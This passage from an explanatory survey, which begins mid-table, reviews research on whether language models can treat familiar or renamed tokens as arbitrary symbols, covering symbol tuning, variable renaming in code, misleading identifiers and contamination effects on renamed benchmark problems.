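| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 | 26.5 → 53.0 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 23.8 → 57.5 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 | 20.7 → 54.7 |
| Guessing | 42.4 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 50.0 |

Symbol tuning helped every model handle arbitrary labels. Extra instruction tuning for the same number of steps helped much less, so more training alone does not explain the improvement. Symbol tuning also helped beyond classification. On tasks where the model had to infer a rule for changing a list, such as removing its last element, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 37.4% for the smallest model and from 69.5% to 73.1% for the largest.

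With swapped labels, the largest model was right only 20.7% of the time before symbol tuning, which means it usually used the labels in their normal sense. After tuning, it was right 54.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Symbol tuning had weakened the influence of the labels' usual meanings but had not taught the model to follow the new ones reliably.

The smallest model lost 6.3 points with normal labels. Wei and colleagues suggest that tuning had made it less able to use its prior knowledge, and an experiment with different kinds of symbols supports this. When they tuned the same model with numbers alone, its accuracy rose to 66.9% with normal labels but reached only 33.3% with swapped labels. Tuning with words alone gave the best results on swapped labels and the worst on normal ones, apparently because the small model learned to ignore the meanings of words even when they would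 help.

The larger models avoided this loss. Their scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, changed by no more than about one point. Variety also mattered, since tuning on just one or two task collections improved performance with arbitrary labels but could harm it with normal ones.

Symbol tuning randomises much less than lexinvariant training does, because it replaces only the labels with arbitrary symbols and leaves the reviews in ordinary English. Most of the new test symbols were also words, numbers and letters that had appeared in pretraining. The experiment is therefore evidence that large models can learn to treat familiar tokens as arbitrary symbols, but it doesn't establish that they can handle unseen tokens.

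### Renamed variables in code

Programs can be relabelled much more cleanly than ordinary language. A function `area(width, height)` that returns `width * height` behaves the same when rewritten as `v0(v1, v2)` returning `v1 * v2`. A model asked to predict the result for 3 and 4 should answer 12 in both cases. But a model asked what the function is for has lost evidence, because nothing in the second version suggests a rectangle. A fall in accuracy after renaming can therefore mean different things depending on the task.

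The choice of new names also matters. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) uses both numbered names such as v0 and v1 and random strings of letters and digits. Random strings remove the meaning of a name, but the tokeniser may split them into unusual pieces. Some tests listed in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) replace names with words of similar meaning, which removes much less information.

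Misleading names can do more harm than meaningless ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites an experiment in which models related to CodeBERT, an older code model, did worse with shuffled or misleading variable names than with random strings. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. The model may have relied on the names more than on the code's behaviour, or it may have left unchanged whatever looked acceptable.

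*Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) tested models on summarising code after replacing all function and variable names with random ones. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on text alone scored 15.2% lower than it did with the original names. A version that also received a graph of the program's structure scored only 0.3% lower. Another language model graded the summaries, so the exact figures depend partly on how that model grades. The results suggest that the structure still contains much of the information needed for a summary, but that a model trained on text alone does not fully use it.

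The graph-assisted model had not trained on renamed code. *ObscuraCoder* (2025) is closer to the randomised-symbol experiments, because it pretrains code models to reconstruct original programs from obscured ones. According to *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026), the training inputs replace names with placeholders that mark what kind of name is missing. This probably teaches something different from random renaming. A model can recognise a placeholder as meaningless, just as Huang and colleagues' models could have recognised random vectors by their length, so it isn't trained to rely less on names that look normal. It also learns to supply the conventional name for a piece of code, which strengthens the link between names and structure instead of removing it.

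Other researchers cannot easily test this, because *More Context, Mixed Results* found no public copies of the trained ObscuraCoder models. A direct test would be to train one model on ordinary code and another on the same code with new, normal-looking names in every file, then compare them on code with neutral and misleading names. The tasks should include predicting a program's output, where names carry no information about the right answer.

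### What pretraining has already randomised

Ordinary text and code already contain a weak form of random renaming. "Tom" is a different person in different stories, and x may be a coordinate in one program and a price in the next. A model trained on billions of such documents gets a lot of practice in using context to work out what a name refers to. In the theory of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, training on a greater variety of symbols lowers the error on new symbols, and large collections of text contain far more variety than any of the artificial tasks.

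This makes it hard to compare large models with small ones. Large models have more parameters, more training data and more varied symbols, so their greater robustness to new names could come from any of these. Researchers could isolate the effect of symbol variety by training models of the same size on two versions of the same code, one with ordinary variable names and one in which every name always has the same role.

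Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is a further problem. If a model has memorised a GSM8K problem, changing the numbers makes the memorised answer wrong, so accuracy may fall even if the model reasons equally well about both versions. Changing only the names leaves the answer the same, so a model that recognises the problem about Oliver's kiwis can still answer 190 when Maria picks plums. Good performance on renamed problems may therefore overstate the model's ability to reason from structure. New problems, each written with several sets of names, would avoid both difficulties.

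*To See the Unseen* links the fragility of large models on renamed problems to the failures of small transformers on unseen symbols. Both may come from relying on stored associations, but the tests differ because the renamed problems use words like "Bob", "Lauren" and "bunnies", which have well-trained embeddings that are easy to tell apart. A closer test for large models would compare familiar names with tokens that never occurred in training, like the unused ones in Gemma 3, in the same problems.
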